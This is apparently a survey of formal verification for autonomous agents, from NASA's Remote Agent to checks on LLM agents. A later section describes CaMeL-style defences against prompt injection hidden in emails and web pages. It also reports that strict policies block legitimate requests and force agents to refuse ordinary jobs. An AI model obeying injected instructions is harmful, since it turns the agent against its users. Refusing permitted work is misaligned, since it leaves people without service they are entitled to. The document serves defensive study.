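Real numbers also make a model infinite. A clock can show infinitely many times, but UPPAAL can group the times that satisfy the same conditions, which leaves finitely many cases. No such grouping works in general for vehicles that turn and accelerate. Checking whether vehicles avoid collisions is undecidable in Gu's continuous model, so Gu replaced it with a step-by-step model that allows all the same behaviour and possibly more. As with merged states, if the new model passes, the original does too, but a failure may be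 a false alarm.

The difficulty is similar when a neural network chooses the agent's actions from numerical inputs. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose networks use ReLU units, in environments that can respond to each action in several ways. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

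No algorithm can always decide whether a system made up of a network and its environment eventually reaches a certain kind of state. The proof stores the memory of an arbitrary computer in the digits of two real numbers. The system moves along this memory by multiplying one number by ten and dividing the other by ten, which takes only simple arithmetic. The environment does all the computing, so the network can output the same value every time. The problem is undecidable because the numbers have unlimited precision and the system can run for unlimited time, so using a very small network doesn't help.

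The problem becomes decidable if each time operator has a limit, as in "no collision within 10 steps". Akintunde and colleagues call this language bounded CTL. Checking a bounded CTL property is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as LTL model checking. The best upper bound they found is coNEXPTIME, which allows exponential time to verify a proposed counterexample. If a check must follow every branch, the constraints can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With three outcomes per action, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches. Bounded safety is easier because its counterexample is a single run. It is coNP-complete, like proving that a Boolean formula has no solution.

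Their tool turns the check into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit records whether the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Once the solver fixes these variables, the rest of the problem is linear. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the requirement holds.

One test used an agent crossing a slippery 3 × 3 grid with two holes. Its network had two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 1,500 weights. The agent avoided the holes for all ten steps, whichever way it slipped, but it wasn't guaranteed to reach the goal by a given step. The other test used nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. In one run, the aircraft was descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an aircraft below it. The networks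 advised a climb each second, but after three seconds the aircraft were only 98 feet apart vertically, which breached the required 100 feet. This was not yet a near-collision, because they were still 22 seconds from meeting horizontally.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this work to several agents whose networks remember earlier observations, and to LTL requirements without a time limit. Without a time limit, the problem is again undecidable, so the paper's tool sometimes returns "unknown". To prove that something is always true, the tool searches for an invariant, a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, it searches for a run that loops forever without it happening.

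The tool first makes a quick estimate by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The estimate can be too pessimistic because it ignores connections between quantities. In one example, a unit repeatedly adds *y*₁ − *y*₂ to a running total that can't fall below zero. Taken separately, *y*₁ can be as high as 1 and *y*₂ as low as 0, so the estimate lets the total rise by 1 at every step. But both depend on the same inputs, and *y*₁ is never larger than *y*₂, so the total stays at zero. When the estimate is inconclusive, the tool solves the exact constraints, using the estimated ranges to settle some of the yes-or-no variables in advance.

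The tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole on a moving cart within the chosen limits forever. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The checks replaced the trigonometry in the physics with straight-line approximations, so the proofs apply only to this approximate model of the cart.

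Hosseini and colleagues also compared three methods on a simulated moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The lander's tilt had to be less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues' earlier method for networks with memory | Hosseini and Lomuscio's earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 5.8 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
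| 5 | 8,649 seconds | 78 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 | Over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 seconds | 396 seconds |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over the second method as about tenfold for the longer runs, but by their own timings it is a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps. This is real progress, although the networks have a few dozen units and the runs are short. Language models have billions of weights, so this approach is far from able to verify an LLM agent's choices.

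### An order for trying the remedies

It makes sense to begin with remedies that are cheap and preserve the meaning of the result:

1. Run a bounded check for short violations. If it finds a real one, the engineer can fix the agent before spending time on a larger search.
2. Remove what the requirement doesn't depend on, by slicing a BDI program or by deleting facts from a handwritten model.
3. Choose a search that fits the system: symmetry reduction for identical agents, partial-order reduction for agents that mostly work independently, and binary decision diagrams for a single agent with unrestricted percepts.
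4. If the agents are copies and their number may change, look for a cutoff. A check of two or three agents may then replace a check of ten.
5. Merge states and refine the model when false alarms appear, provided that the requirement is about all runs.
6. Restrict what the agents may do, for instance to a learned plan, and check the restricted system. The real agents must then obey the same restriction.
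7. If the full check is still too large, settle for a bounded result, publish the number of steps with it, and monitor the requirement while the agent runs.

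## What checks on spacecraft, aircraft and underwater vehicles found and missed

The best-documented use of these methods on software for a real vehicle is Remote Agent, a NASA program that took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. It was the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft. Model checking had found errors in one part of it two years earlier, but a nearly identical error in another part stopped the program during the flight.

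### Remote Agent before the flight

Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned mission goals into sequences of tasks, an executive carried out the tasks by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out which components had failed. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers checked the core of the executive with SPIN in April and May 1997. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) gives a longer account of that check.

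The executive ran several tasks at once, and two of them could require opposite conditions, such as the camera being on and the camera being off. Each task therefore had to lock any condition it depended on by making an entry in a shared table. If a locked condition failed unexpectedly, a background process called the daemon had to detect the failure and interrupt the tasks that depended on that condition.

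The researchers modelled the operations on this table and left out almost everything else. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became 500 lines of Promela, with a small, fixed number of tasks and conditions. They checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends. They wrote this as an assertion, a test placed at the end of each task's code.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops. They wrote this in LTL as G(*broken* ⇒ F *informed*), which is the response pattern.

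SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and never took more than about 20 seconds. Writing the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week.

The work exposed five errors. One violated the first requirement because the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the code against such interruptions, but not the release. Three more errors violated the second requirement, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its detailed account describes only the first four that way. According to Nelson and Pecheur's *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*, the executive's developers considered four of the five important and thought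 ordinary testing would have missed them.

One of the errors in the daemon turned out to matter a great deal. The daemon slept until an event woke it, such as a change on board the spacecraft. Each event also increased a counter, so that the daemon could tell whether anything had happened while it was busy. SPIN returned this run:

1. The daemon finishes a check, compares the counter with the value it last recorded, and finds no new events. It is now going to sleep.
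2. Before it does, a condition fails. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
3. The daemon goes to sleep without having noticed the failure.

The researchers suggested making the comparison and the start of the sleep a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt.

### The same mistake in flight

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by seven the next morning, when it became clear that it had not carried out a command. The executive was stuck, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Engineers interrupted the experiment, found the cause that afternoon, and achieved the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. They wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had been tested little and the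 problem was very unlikely to recur.

The cause was another gap between comparing a counter and going to sleep, but this time the consequences were worse. The process that missed its signal was supposed to signal a second process, which could not signal back until it had received that signal, so each waited for the other indefinitely.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this deadlock, although the team had found between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months. The deadlock occurred only if an event arrived within a very short interval, and the testers could not control the timing.

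The 1997 check never covered the faulty code, which was in a different part of the executive that the programmers wrote after the check had ended. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had set out to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent, and did not have the resources to check the whole program. Still, they had already described the mistake and its remedy, and somebody who searched the newer code for the same pattern would probably have found the error without a model checker.

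After the flight, the researchers gave themselves a weekend to find the error without help from the flight team. One group read the source code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which wasn't told where the suspected error was, wrote a small model of those lines in Java. An early version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java into Promela, reported the deadlock on Sunday morning.

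Havelund and colleagues regard this as a clear demonstration that model checking can find errors that testing misses. It is weaker evidence that model checking can find errors without prior clues, because both groups knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both recognised the pattern from 1997. The earlier check is better evidence of that, since SPIN found this kind of error two years before the flight without any hint that it existed.

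### Livingstone's description of the hardware

Livingstone needed another kind of check because it combines a general reasoning program with a description of the particular spacecraft, and a mistake in the description can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if the program works perfectly. The description lists the normal and failed modes of every component. A valve, for example, may be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flows through it when it is closed. Livingstone uses the description to predict what the sensors should show after each command. If the readings differ, it searches for the most likely set of failures that would explain them.

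Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, present a translator that turns these descriptions into input for SMV, the predecessor of NuSMV, and turns any counterexample back into Livingstone's own terms. One of their requirements is a CTL formula about a plant designed to make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere:

AG(¬*broken* ⇒ EF *flow* = *high*)

The formula means that whenever no component is broken, there is some way to reach a high flow through a certain valve. EF is the right operator because nothing in the description forces anyone to open the valve. Pecheur and Simmons use the formula to illustrate the translation and do not report whether it holds.

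A pass would be less reassuring than it looks. Livingstone's descriptions allow a component to fail at any moment, so the path to a high flow might be one on which the valve sticks open. An engineer who wants to know that the plant can get there in working order needs a stronger formula:

AG(¬*broken* ⇒ E[¬*broken* U (¬*broken* ∧ *flow* = *high*)])

Most of the published results concern simpler requirements. The translator can generate checks that no two transitions out of a mode apply at once, that at least one always applies, and that every mode is reachable. Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan report in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that these checks found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 descriptions, which had already been extensively tested. The checks found significant bugs, including contradictory constraints and modes that could never occur, in descriptions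 of an indoor and an outdoor robot that had not been extensively tested. The number of bugs a model checker finds evidently depends a good deal on how much testing the developers have already done.

The fuel plant model was far larger than anything in the Remote Agent check, with 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ reachable states according to *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001). The ordinary version of SMV ran out of memory, but a modified version took 29 seconds to check whether all 163 component modes were reachable. The larger state count doesn't make this check more thorough than SPIN's search of 200,000 states. Valves and tanks put few constraints on the order of events, so every state of the plant is within three steps of the start, which suits a search with binary decision diagrams. The executive had fewer states, but its errors occurred in long and unusual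 sequences of steps.

The most instructive result comes from the fuel system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. In *Verification of Embedded Software from Mars to Actions* (Pecheur, 2009), the question is whether a diagnosis program can always tell if a venting valve is closed or stuck open, assuming that nothing else has failed. The engineers answered it by putting two copies of the description side by side and forcing both to receive the same commands and show the same sensor readings. They then checked that the combined model never reaches a state in which the valve is stuck open in copy 1 and closed in copy 2:

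AG ¬(*stuck_open*₁ ∧ *closed*₂)

The requirement failed. NuSMV returned two histories that looked identical from outside, one ending with the valve stuck open and the other with it closed. No diagnosis program working from that description could have told them apart. The specialists corrected the description. If the description had been accurate, the same result would have meant that the vehicle needed an extra sensor, and changing the description until the check passed would have hidden a real problem.

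None of these checks covers Livingstone's reasoning program. Pecheur warns in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a sound reasoning program with a sensible description may still give the wrong answer, because it takes shortcuts and can miss an explanation that exists. A later tool, Livingstone PathFinder, therefore runs the real program in a simulator and backs up to try different commands and failures. However, Pecheur explains in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* that the simulator by default uses the same description as the diagnosis program. If that description is wrong about a valve, both will make the same error.

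### A pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

An aviation regulator needs evidence that a program can take over decisions a pilot would normally make. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for such a program. Fifteen describe good airmanship and came from interviews with experts, and the other eight came from the Rules of the Air.

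The program is a BDI agent written in Gwendolen. It takes the aircraft from the ramp through taxying, take-off, cruise and landing, and handles emergency avoidance. A conventional flight control system moves the control surfaces. The researchers checked the agent with AJPF, using its version of LTL plus an operator, A, for the agent's actions. A rule about clearance could read G(A *take_off* ⇒ B *clearance*), "whenever the agent takes off, it believes it has clearance". An agent could pass this check and still take off without a controller's clearance if its belief were wrong.

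For many of the rules, the researchers let the agent's sensors report any combination of facts, as in the satellite checks. That doesn't work for a rule about distance, because a sensor report such as "aircraft nearby" contains no number. So they built a second model of the surroundings that included distances and times, and used it to verify that the agent always stays at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft.

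Webster and colleagues assumed that 500 feet would be a safe distance between aircraft. In the Rules of the Air, that figure belongs to a rule about low flying. The rule about other aircraft forbids flying so close as to create a danger of collision, but gives no distance. The assumption is reasonable for a first demonstration, but two aircraft flying straight at each other at 100 knots each would cover 500 feet in about a second and a half. A model checker can establish that the agent keeps to the 500-foot limit, but only someone who knows about flying can judge whether that limit is enough to satisfy the rule.

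The check found that a version of the agent violated one of the requirements. The researchers traced the error, corrected the program and repeated the check.

They also connected the agent to a virtual aircraft in a flight simulator. Simulation runs can show where the second model is inaccurate, for instance if the aircraft turns more slowly than the model allows. The engineer can then correct the model and repeat the check. This is a sensible way to test assumptions that model checking leaves untested. But the simulator is also a model, and if the same people supply the physics for both, both may contain the same mistake.

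### Faults in an underwater vehicle

Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues studied Autosub6000, a vehicle for exploring the deep ocean, in *Verifying Fault Tolerance and Self-Diagnosability of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2011). They started with the engineers' Simulink model rather than writing a description from scratch. A compiler converted the model's continuous quantities into a finite number of values, and another step automatically injected faults. They then used MCMAS to check whether the vehicle could withstand the faults, diagnose them and recover.

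MCMAS suits this problem because diagnosis is a matter of knowledge. If D is the diagnosis program, Pecheur writes the requirement that D can always tell whether fault F is present as:

AG(K_D *F* ∨ K_D ¬*F*)

This requirement is often too strong. A closed valve and one that is stuck closed look the same until somebody orders the valve to open. A more realistic requirement is AG(*F* ⇒ AF K_D *F*), which gives D time to detect a permanent fault. It still fails if the model allows runs in which nobody ever uses the valve, so the engineer has to add an assumption about how the crew or the control program behaves.

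Unlike a model in which every component works, a model with injected faults makes the engineer's assumptions about failure explicit, but the result covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Converting sensor readings to finitely many values can also hide a fault. If the model divides depth into broad ranges, the reading from a slowly drifting depth sensor may stay in the right range for a long time, and the model will treat the sensor as healthy.

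### Why a violation is better evidence than a pass

When SPIN reported a violation in the Remote Agent model, the researchers could follow the run in the Lisp code to see whether it was possible there. All the errors they found in the model were also errors in the code. When a requirement passed, they had no run to check. They had simplified the program by hand without proving that the simplifications preserved errors, and they acknowledge that the model may have omitted some of the program's errors.

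A seemingly harmless simplification in the weekend model changed its behaviour. The real event counter grows without limit, which would give infinitely many states, so the Java version counted 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. If three events arrive while a process is busy, the real counter goes up by three and the process detects the change. The model's counter is back where it started, so the process detects no change and goes to sleep. The model therefore includes a run that can't happen in the real system, and omits the run in which the process detects the three events.

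Havelund and colleagues later used an automatic tool to replace the counters with facts about them, such as whether the process's counter and the event's counter were equal. When a new event arrives, counters that were equal become unequal. If they were already unequal, and no other recorded fact determines whether they are now equal, the tool allows both possibilities. Like a model with merged states, the smaller model keeps every run of the original, so if it meets a requirement about all runs, the original does too. This result applies only to the Java program, though, which somebody had translated from Lisp by hand.

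Pecheur reports that some researchers regard model checking of software mainly as a way to find errors, because of such simplifications and because a successful check applies only to the number of components modelled. This view seems to understate what a check can show when it runs the agent's own program or uses a model proved to include every run of that program. It is about right for most models written by hand from existing code.

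Even a perfect model of the program leaves some questions unanswered. Simmons and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the interpreter that runs the program is correct, whether the program is correct when considered by itself, and whether the program and its surroundings together do what people need. Their work deals only with the second. They leave the interpreter to its designers and consider the surroundings too poorly understood to model. For a vehicle, the owner usually cares most about the third question.

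### How much a coarse model can catch

Defenders of simple models reasonably argue that many serious errors don't depend on the missing detail. The SPIN model of the executive had one-sixth as many lines as the program and left out spacecraft physics, but it still exposed four errors that the developers took seriously. Luckcuck's argument for simple models is based on a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced 32 of 33 field bugs in a low-fidelity simulation.

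Remote Agent's team tested it on seven set-ups, from ordinary workstations with simulated hardware to the spacecraft itself. The team found most problems on the less realistic set-ups, and the final rehearsals with mission control revealed only minor ones. This is partly because the simple set-ups were available earlier and could run far more tests. According to Nelson and Pecheur, the workstation version ran 35 times faster than real time, on as many machines as the team wanted, while there was only one high-fidelity testbed of each kind and it ran in real time.

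However, evidence from simulation applies only partly to formal models. A low-fidelity simulation normally simplifies the physics but runs the robot's real program, including its bugs, while a handwritten formal model replaces the program as well. The 32 bugs suggest that an engineer can often do without accurate terrain or friction, but not that a 500-line summary of the code would still contain the bugs.

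Sotiropoulos and colleagues also knew which bugs they were trying to reproduce. Arranging the conditions for a known failure is easier than choosing a model and a requirement that will expose an unknown one.

The comparison understates what formal models can do in one respect, because a simulator tries only some of the possible timings. For this reason, the Remote Agent deadlock went undetected through hundreds of hours on realistic equipment. The simulation evidence applies best to tools such as AJPF and Livingstone PathFinder, which run the real program and simplify only its environment. Handwritten models are better judged by the errors they have exposed in real code. That record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from the researchers who did the checks.

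### A checklist for a passing result

Somebody who receives a report that "the agent has passed verification" can ask the people who did the work these questions:

1. **Which version of which parts did you check?** Ask for a list of the modules left out and of everything that has changed since. The code that stopped Remote Agent did not exist at the time of the check.
2. **What does each formula mean in plain words?** Somebody who knows the application, and not only the logic, should confirm that it captures the rule. If it contains a number, ask where the number came from.
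3. **Is the requirement about the world or about the agent's beliefs?** If it is about beliefs, ask what evidence there is that the sensors and messages behind them are reliable.
4. **Does it require that something will happen, or only that it can?** If it can, ask to see the path, and check that it doesn't depend on a lucky failure.
5. **Could the requirement have passed vacuously?** Ask for a run in which the situation it describes actually occurs.
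6. **Was the search complete?** Ask how many agents, tasks and messages the model contained, and whether the search stopped after a fixed number of steps.
7. **What can the surroundings do in the model?** Ask for the list of possible sensor readings, faults and human responses, and whether two faults can happen together. Then ask for every assumption that rules something out, with the reason for believing it.
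8. **How did you get from the code to the model?** If a person wrote the model, ask who compared it with the code. If a tool simplified it, ask whether the tool keeps every run of the original.
9. **What happened to the earlier failures?** Few models pass at the first attempt. Find out whether each failure led to a change in the agent, the model, the requirement or the assumptions.
10. **Can the check detect a fault that you know about?** Ask the engineers to put an old bug back into the program and repeat the work. If the requirement still passes, either the model leaves out the code that matters or the requirement doesn't cover it.
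11. **What happens if the result is wrong?** Ask about tests of the complete system, monitoring in service, and the means of stopping the agent. The designers of the Remote Agent experiment made sure that a single command from the ground could switch it off.

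## Checking agents built on language models

NASA's researchers modeled Remote Agent from the rules its programmers had written in thousands of lines of Lisp. Researchers can't model an LLM agent this way because nobody has written down the rules by which the language model chooses the agent's next action.

Listing the language model's states is hopeless too. Its output depends on all its input text, including the instructions, the conversation and every tool result. If it reads text as tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens, and agents often work with thousands of tokens. An engineer can't safely merge similar texts into one state, because changing a single word can change the agent's action. The methods that work for networks with a few dozen units can't handle anything near this scale.

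A language model only produces text, and it takes ordinary software to carry out any action that text specifies. Researchers therefore check what that software can read, such as a plan the language model has written, a workflow that limits the language model's choices, or each tool call before it takes effect.

### Turning a written plan into states

A plan is easiest to check when it is a program, as in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL protects agents against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other outside text by dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts details from outside text but can't call tools. Hidden instructions therefore can't change the plan, but they might still change a detail such as an address, so CaMeL records where each value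 came from and checks this record whenever the plan calls a tool.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of the whole plan before the first tool call. Suppose the restart agent worked this way and wrote the following plan, in which `ask_reader` passes a question to the quarantined model:

```
report = read_ticket(ticket_id)
host   = ask_reader("Which server does this report name?", report)
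restart_server(host)
```

CaMeLoT would process it in five steps:

1. It parses the program and divides it into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It labels each value with its origin. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. If CaMeLoT can't tell before the run whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as tainted.
3. It builds a state machine that follows the program from call to call. At a branch, the machine can go either way, and at a loop it can repeat or leave. Facts such as "the agent has requested approval" stay true once they become true.
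4. It selects the policies that concern the plan's tools, written in CTL, and gives them to nuXmv with the state machine.
5. If a policy fails, it describes the counterexample in plain language and asks the privileged model to revise the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the permitted number of attempts runs out.

For the plan above, the machine is a straight line:

| State | Facts true there | Next state |
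|---|---|---|
| p₀ | start | p₁ |
| p₁ | calls `read_ticket` | p₂ |
| p₂ | calls `ask_reader` | p₃ |
| p₃ | calls `restart_server`, *host_tainted* | p₄ |
| p₄ | done | p₄ |

The policy AG(*call_restart* ⇒ *host_trusted*) allows the agent to restart only servers named by a trusted source, and it fails at p₃. If the user's request also named the server, the privileged model could revise the plan to use that name. If the user asked the agent to restart whichever server the ticket names, no revised plan will satisfy the policy, and the agent has to refuse a legitimate job.

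The state machine ignores the conditions on branches and loops, which causes false alarms. Suppose a plan requests approval if a server is important, and later restarts the server if it is important. Both tests always give the same result in reality, but the state machine includes a path that skips the request and still restarts the server. For requirements about all paths, these extra paths can make the checker reject a safe plan, but they can't make it accept an unsafe one.

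### What the plan checks caught

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's security policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools. They could fully check 22 of the 28 policies before execution. The other six depended at least partly on facts that exist only during the run. The researchers then gave both systems the same 97 tasks, with plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

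| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The plan succeeded under both systems | 42 |
| Both systems allowed the plan, but it didn't do the job | 22 |
| Both systems blocked the plan | 17 |
| The plan succeeded only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The plan succeeded only under CaMeL | 7 |

Excluding the 22 plans that failed under both systems, CaMeL and CaMeLoT disagreed on 16 of 75 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to CaMeL's use of information from the run, such as who may read a file. Some of the seven disagreements in the other direction probably arose because CaMeLoT treats uncertain values as tainted.

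None of these tasks contained hidden instructions, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked came from ordinary requests. Some might have passed after revision, but revision was switched off for policy violations in this test. Still, strict policies block a noticeable number of plans for ordinary requests, and checking the policies earlier doesn't eliminate the problem.

A second experiment used an agent that handles security alerts. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan of eight tool calls, seven CTL rules and, for each rule, a variant of the plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that a language model wrote in response to careless requests. The experiment is good evidence that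 the translation and the check work, but it can't show how often real plans go wrong.

One of the seven rules is weaker than its description. It is meant to require human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, but its formula requires only that the agent has *requested* approval. The safe plan sends the request and isolates the computer in the next line of code, without checking the reply. If the response team refused, the agent would still isolate the computer unless the approval tool itself stopped the plan. CaMeLoT can't detect this because it treats tools as black boxes. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest adding descriptions of what each tool guarantees.

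They also remark that LTL would have been enough for their examples. That is true of all seven rules, but not of a requirement that CaMeLoT extracted from a user's request to check recent transactions and change the password if any looked suspicious:

AG(*call_get_transactions* ⇒ EF *call_update_password*)

Like R3, this requirement has "some path" inside "every path", which LTL can't express. It is also weak, because the state machine ignores the condition, so a plan that changed the password only when *nothing* looked suspicious would pass.

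### Checking the workflow around the language model

Many developers build agents from a fixed graph of steps, some of which call a language model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from programs written with four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It looks for structural mistakes, such as a step with no exit, and checks rules about the order of steps by combining each rule's automaton with the graph.

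For example, the developer of an agent that sorts email into urgent and normal might add a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forget to connect it to the step that sends them. Testers who tried only urgent messages would miss the error, but a search of the graph would find the dead end.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, including a brainstorming team whose members took turns forever, and ten had no human review step. These rates don't show how common such mistakes are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical errors. Comparing the search with ten random runs of each workflow was more informative. The search found a draft email that could skip human review, on a path none of the random runs had taken.

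The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each, so speed isn't a concern yet. It matters more whether the graph describes the agent correctly. For LangGraph, the tool identifies a human review step by searching for "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager approval". The basic check also tests only whether the workflow has a human step anywhere. An owner would usually want the optional, stricter check, which requires a human step on every path to a sensitive tool.

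If the language model can call any tool in any order, the graph has hardly any structure to check. *AgentVerify* (2026) proposes placing the language model inside a larger state machine that describes the surrounding software, with states such as "waiting for a person" or "calling a tool". Wherever the language model has a choice, every option is a possible transition. The requirements are written in LTL, and the paper supplies 23 templates, including rules that the agent runs code only in an isolated environment and that every request for an outside service gets a response.

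The earlier model of the airline-refund agent treated the language model the same way. A safety property passes only if the surrounding software enforces it, as the lock on the refund tool does. A requirement that the agent eventually finishes will usually fail, because the language model might keep choosing other actions. The check therefore examines the software and shows the engineer which rules currently depend on the language model choosing well.

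The results in *AgentVerify* come from recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo in 15 artificial scenarios, not from a search of all the agent's possible choices. Checking the complete recordings was 86.67% accurate, compared with 80% for simple conditions attached to each action. This is a difference of one scenario and wasn't statistically significant. A monitor that used LTL rules during the run was only 6.67% accurate, because the violations were spread over more steps than its time limits allowed. Checking a recording is much weaker than model checking the agent, since it covers only that run.

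Some of the templates also depend on judgements that no state machine can make. For example, one template forbids deceptive replies. Its formula is simple, but a person or another system must first decide which replies are deceptive, and mistakes in those decisions can make the result of the check wrong.

### When a language model writes the model or the requirement

Most plans and requirements are in ordinary language, so an obvious idea is to have a language model translate them into a form that a model checker can use. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans from a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark. For each plan, the language model had to write a NuSMV model, with variables for the facts and a transition for each action, and an LTL formula stating that the plan eventually reaches its goal.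 NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

The F1 score in the table combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that were accepted.

| Language model | Method | Output NuSMV couldn't read | F1 score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Writes a formal model | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judges the plan directly | – | 80.0% |
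| GPT-5 | Writes a formal model | 6.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | Judges the plan directly | – | 99.7% |

The 96.3% is less impressive beside the last row, which shows that both language models did better without the model checker. GPT-5 also took about a third of the time without it. If unreadable output counts as a mistake, GPT-5 with the model checker was right about roughly 89% of the plans. The formal route does produce a model that a person can inspect, but on this task the risk of mistranslating a plan was larger than the risk of misjudging it directly.

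Ramani and colleagues report that some of the models GPT-5 generated passed without fully reflecting what the plan intended. For example, a plan might read "ask for approval, then restart the server", and the language model might write a transition that makes *approved* true as soon as the agent sends its request. NuSMV would accept the file and R1 would hold, but the result would be worthless because the transition assumes that every request is approved. NuSMV can detect syntax errors, but it can't detect that a model omits a possible outcome, such as a refusal.

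Older evidence suggested that this gap was very large. Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, on which GPT-4o translated descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Of its translations, 96.1% were well formed but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones do much better, although researchers have measured them on different and often easier tasks.

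Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract requirements from the 97 AgentDojo requests. The model chose from a fixed list of forms, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code translated its choices into CTL. For 85 of the 97 requests (87.6%), the required actions it extracted exactly matched the correct set. This score doesn't measure whether the model got the order and conditions of the actions right.

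When language models wrote the CTL themselves, GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely usable formulas for only 12 of the 97 tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96. GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were often unusable because it invented names for facts that didn't exist. With the fixed forms, the formulas for all 97 tasks were usable. Restricting the language model's output is therefore an easy way to remove this kind of error, although the language model can still choose the wrong form.

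*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write rules for holiday, recipe and wedding plans in their own words. The group's earlier tool, VeriPlan, made users fill in templates, which they found too rigid. U-Define translates each rule into LTL, translates it back into English for the user to approve, and checks the plan with a probabilistic model checker. Its rule translations scored 83.12% and its plan translations 97.4%, but these scores measure how closely the text matched a version written by a person. By that measure, R2 is about 95% similar to AG(*waiting* ⇒ EF *done*), which an agent could satisfy while usually ignoring its requests.

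A small difference in wording can keep a rule from matching the plan it is meant to check. One translated rule referred to *mom_external_battery_charger* where the correct name was *mom_takes_battery_charger*. A rule that requires a fact the plan never mentions fails even if the plan meets the intended requirement, while a rule that forbids such a fact passes vacuously.

People make translation mistakes too. Xavier and colleagues list a policy that deployments need approval, but their tool expresses it as "after a deployment, an approval must follow before the next deployment", so a workflow that deployed first and got approval afterwards would pass.

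A practical safeguard is to test each formula on one plan that should pass and one that should fail. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for 20 extracted requirements, and every formula gave the right answer on both plans. Two examples can't prove that a formula is right, but they would have exposed the problem with the deployment policy.

### How long the checked plans are

The plans and runs that researchers have checked are mostly short:

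| Work | What was checked | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | A plan for handling a security alert | 8 tool calls |
| Lee and colleagues | Holiday, recipe and wedding plans | 16–21 steps |
| Dantas and colleagues | Range across the verified systems they reviewed | 5–30 actions |
| *AgentVerify* | Recorded runs | 8–42 steps |

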